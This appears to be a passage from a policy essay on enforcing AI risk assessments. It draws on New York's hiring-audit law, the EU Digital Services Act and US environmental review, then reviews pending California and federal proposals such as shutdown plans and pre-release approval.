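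In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 13 notices and 18 audit reports, with fewer than 5% of the employers having posted an audit.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool influences hiring enough to be covered. One that concludes that its recruiters make the real decisions can post nothing, just like an employer that uses no AI. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is complying with the law or evading it. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which a common rule of thumb suggests discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also had the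 most reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Enforcement was weak too. The city relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one failure to comply. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible failures.

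Local Law 144 requires a fixed method and an independent auditor, which SB 53 does not, yet it seems to have changed little. The simplest repair would be to make every large employer file a short statement about whether it uses software to rank applicants and, if it claims an exemption, why. An inspector could check a random sample of these statements. A company might lie on the form, but it would be much easier to punish a company for a false statement than for saying nothing.

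### What the Digital Services Act changed

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a better precedent for assessments that a regulator enforces. Since August 2023, it has required online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks they pose to society. They must also reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.

The clearest effect came from a duty to assess major new features before launch. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards might be addictive, especially for children, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. In August it promised not to bring them back in the EU, and the Commission made the promise binding. TikTok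 had no other obvious reason to drop a feature it had just launched, so the law almost certainly caused the change. However, the case was about a missing assessment, and it is much harder to prove that a completed assessment is inadequate.

The yearly assessments have a weaker record. A coalition of civil society groups complained that the first ones, which platforms published in late 2024, contained too little data to show whether any safeguard worked. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta but fined nobody in the first year. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, rather than for failing to assess risk properly.

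Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of other things happening to these companies at the time. Enforcement of the DSA also suggests that a regulator will punish a clear breach, such as a missing document, long before it punishes poor judgement, and AI companies should expect the same from the AI Office.

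### Do compulsory assessments change projects?

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer history. The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires it in the United States, doesn't make federal agencies choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the law forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The law therefore lets an agency build a road even after finding that it will destroy a wetland.

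Even so, environmental assessments appear to change projects. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA: Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared what companies first proposed for oil and gas fields in the American Mountain West with what the government approved after the assessment. They found that the approved versions would generally do less environmental damage.

This is better evidence than a survey of participants' opinions, because it compares two versions of the same project. But the researchers compared predicted rather than measured damage, and a company that expects to bargain may begin by asking for more than it needs. The companies also needed the government's permission to drill, whereas a developer that assesses its own model under SB 53 needs nobody's permission to release it. Compulsory AI assessments might therefore have less effect than environmental ones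 until somebody outside the company can refuse a release or attach conditions to it.

### The case against binding rules

The best argument against a detailed mandate is that nobody knows enough to write one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. If a 2025 law had set its limit as a score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it would already be useless, because models had nearly mastered those exercises by mid-2026. Tests are also still unreliable, so a law could force every company to run the same flawed test.

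Lawmakers should keep particular tests out of the statute. They can specify the harm to prevent and require companies to produce evidence, then let an expert agency update the methods, as New York's new office could. They can also make each technical standard expire after two years unless the agency renews it. This gives officials more discretion, so they should have to publish the reasons for their decisions and allow companies to appeal.

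Binding rules can also hurt small firms, which protects the large companies the rules were meant to restrain. The state laws avoid this by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company could also produce a dangerous model, as the legislature acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53. A fairer design would base the required tests on the model's capabilities and the fees on the company's income. A state laboratory could run the most expensive tests for small developers.

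Customers may also lose out if companies avoid places with strict rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that companies have sometimes released models late there or not at all, according to its published summary. Regulation is one of several possible causes. A delay hurts a hospital that wants to use a model to find weaknesses in its software, though it may also give the hospital time to prepare for attackers who use the same model.

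A third danger is defensive paperwork, where a company writes for the judge rather than the person making the decision. American environmental assessments illustrate the risk. The White House's environmental council found that the average final statement between 2013 and 2018 ran to 661 pages, and that the process took four and a half years on average. Very few people can use a document that long to choose between two options. In 2023 Congress responded by limiting most environmental statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and two years. Christoph has a similar worry about the AI Act, that companies will produce documents that satisfy the law but lack useful safety information. An AI regulator could ask for a short main argument, a list of what the company changed because of the assessment, and an appendix with the raw test results. It should then repeat a few of the tests itself.

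More seriously, mandates can reward ignorance, because a firm can't report a risk it has never looked for. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so poor monitoring also delays the deadline. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which helps only if somebody collects those facts.

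Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by requiring companies to look for dangers as well as report them. They could set a minimum amount of testing and monitoring, and punish a company more for missing a danger that an ordinary test would have found than for finding and reporting it. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly waives or reduces penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. Testing by the regulator also helps, because a company gains little by staying ignorant of a problem that someone else is likely to find. Whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks, help too.

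These objections apply more to rigid rules than to enforcement itself. A law can require a company to search for risks, show its evidence and obey an order to stop, while leaving it free to use better methods than the law requires.

### Pending American proposals

California may soon require more than disclosure from AI companies. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for a stronger law, which the governor's office summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors.

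The return of the shutdown power is surprising, because CSIS had found that a similar provision, in a bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was missing from the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. California has also enacted two laws that should increase the supply of auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. One of the new recommendations is to make companies submit to such checks.

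Other states are considering narrower bills. Michigan's would require outside audits, while Massachusetts's would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside assessors.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary testing before release, but it can also act abruptly. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for people who were not American citizens. An order like this forces a company to act, but there is no published standard for the assessment behind it, so companies can't know in advance what would trigger one.

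Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would compel:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model but companies would have no fixed federal limit to meet.
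- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to the permission that an oil company needs before it drills.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
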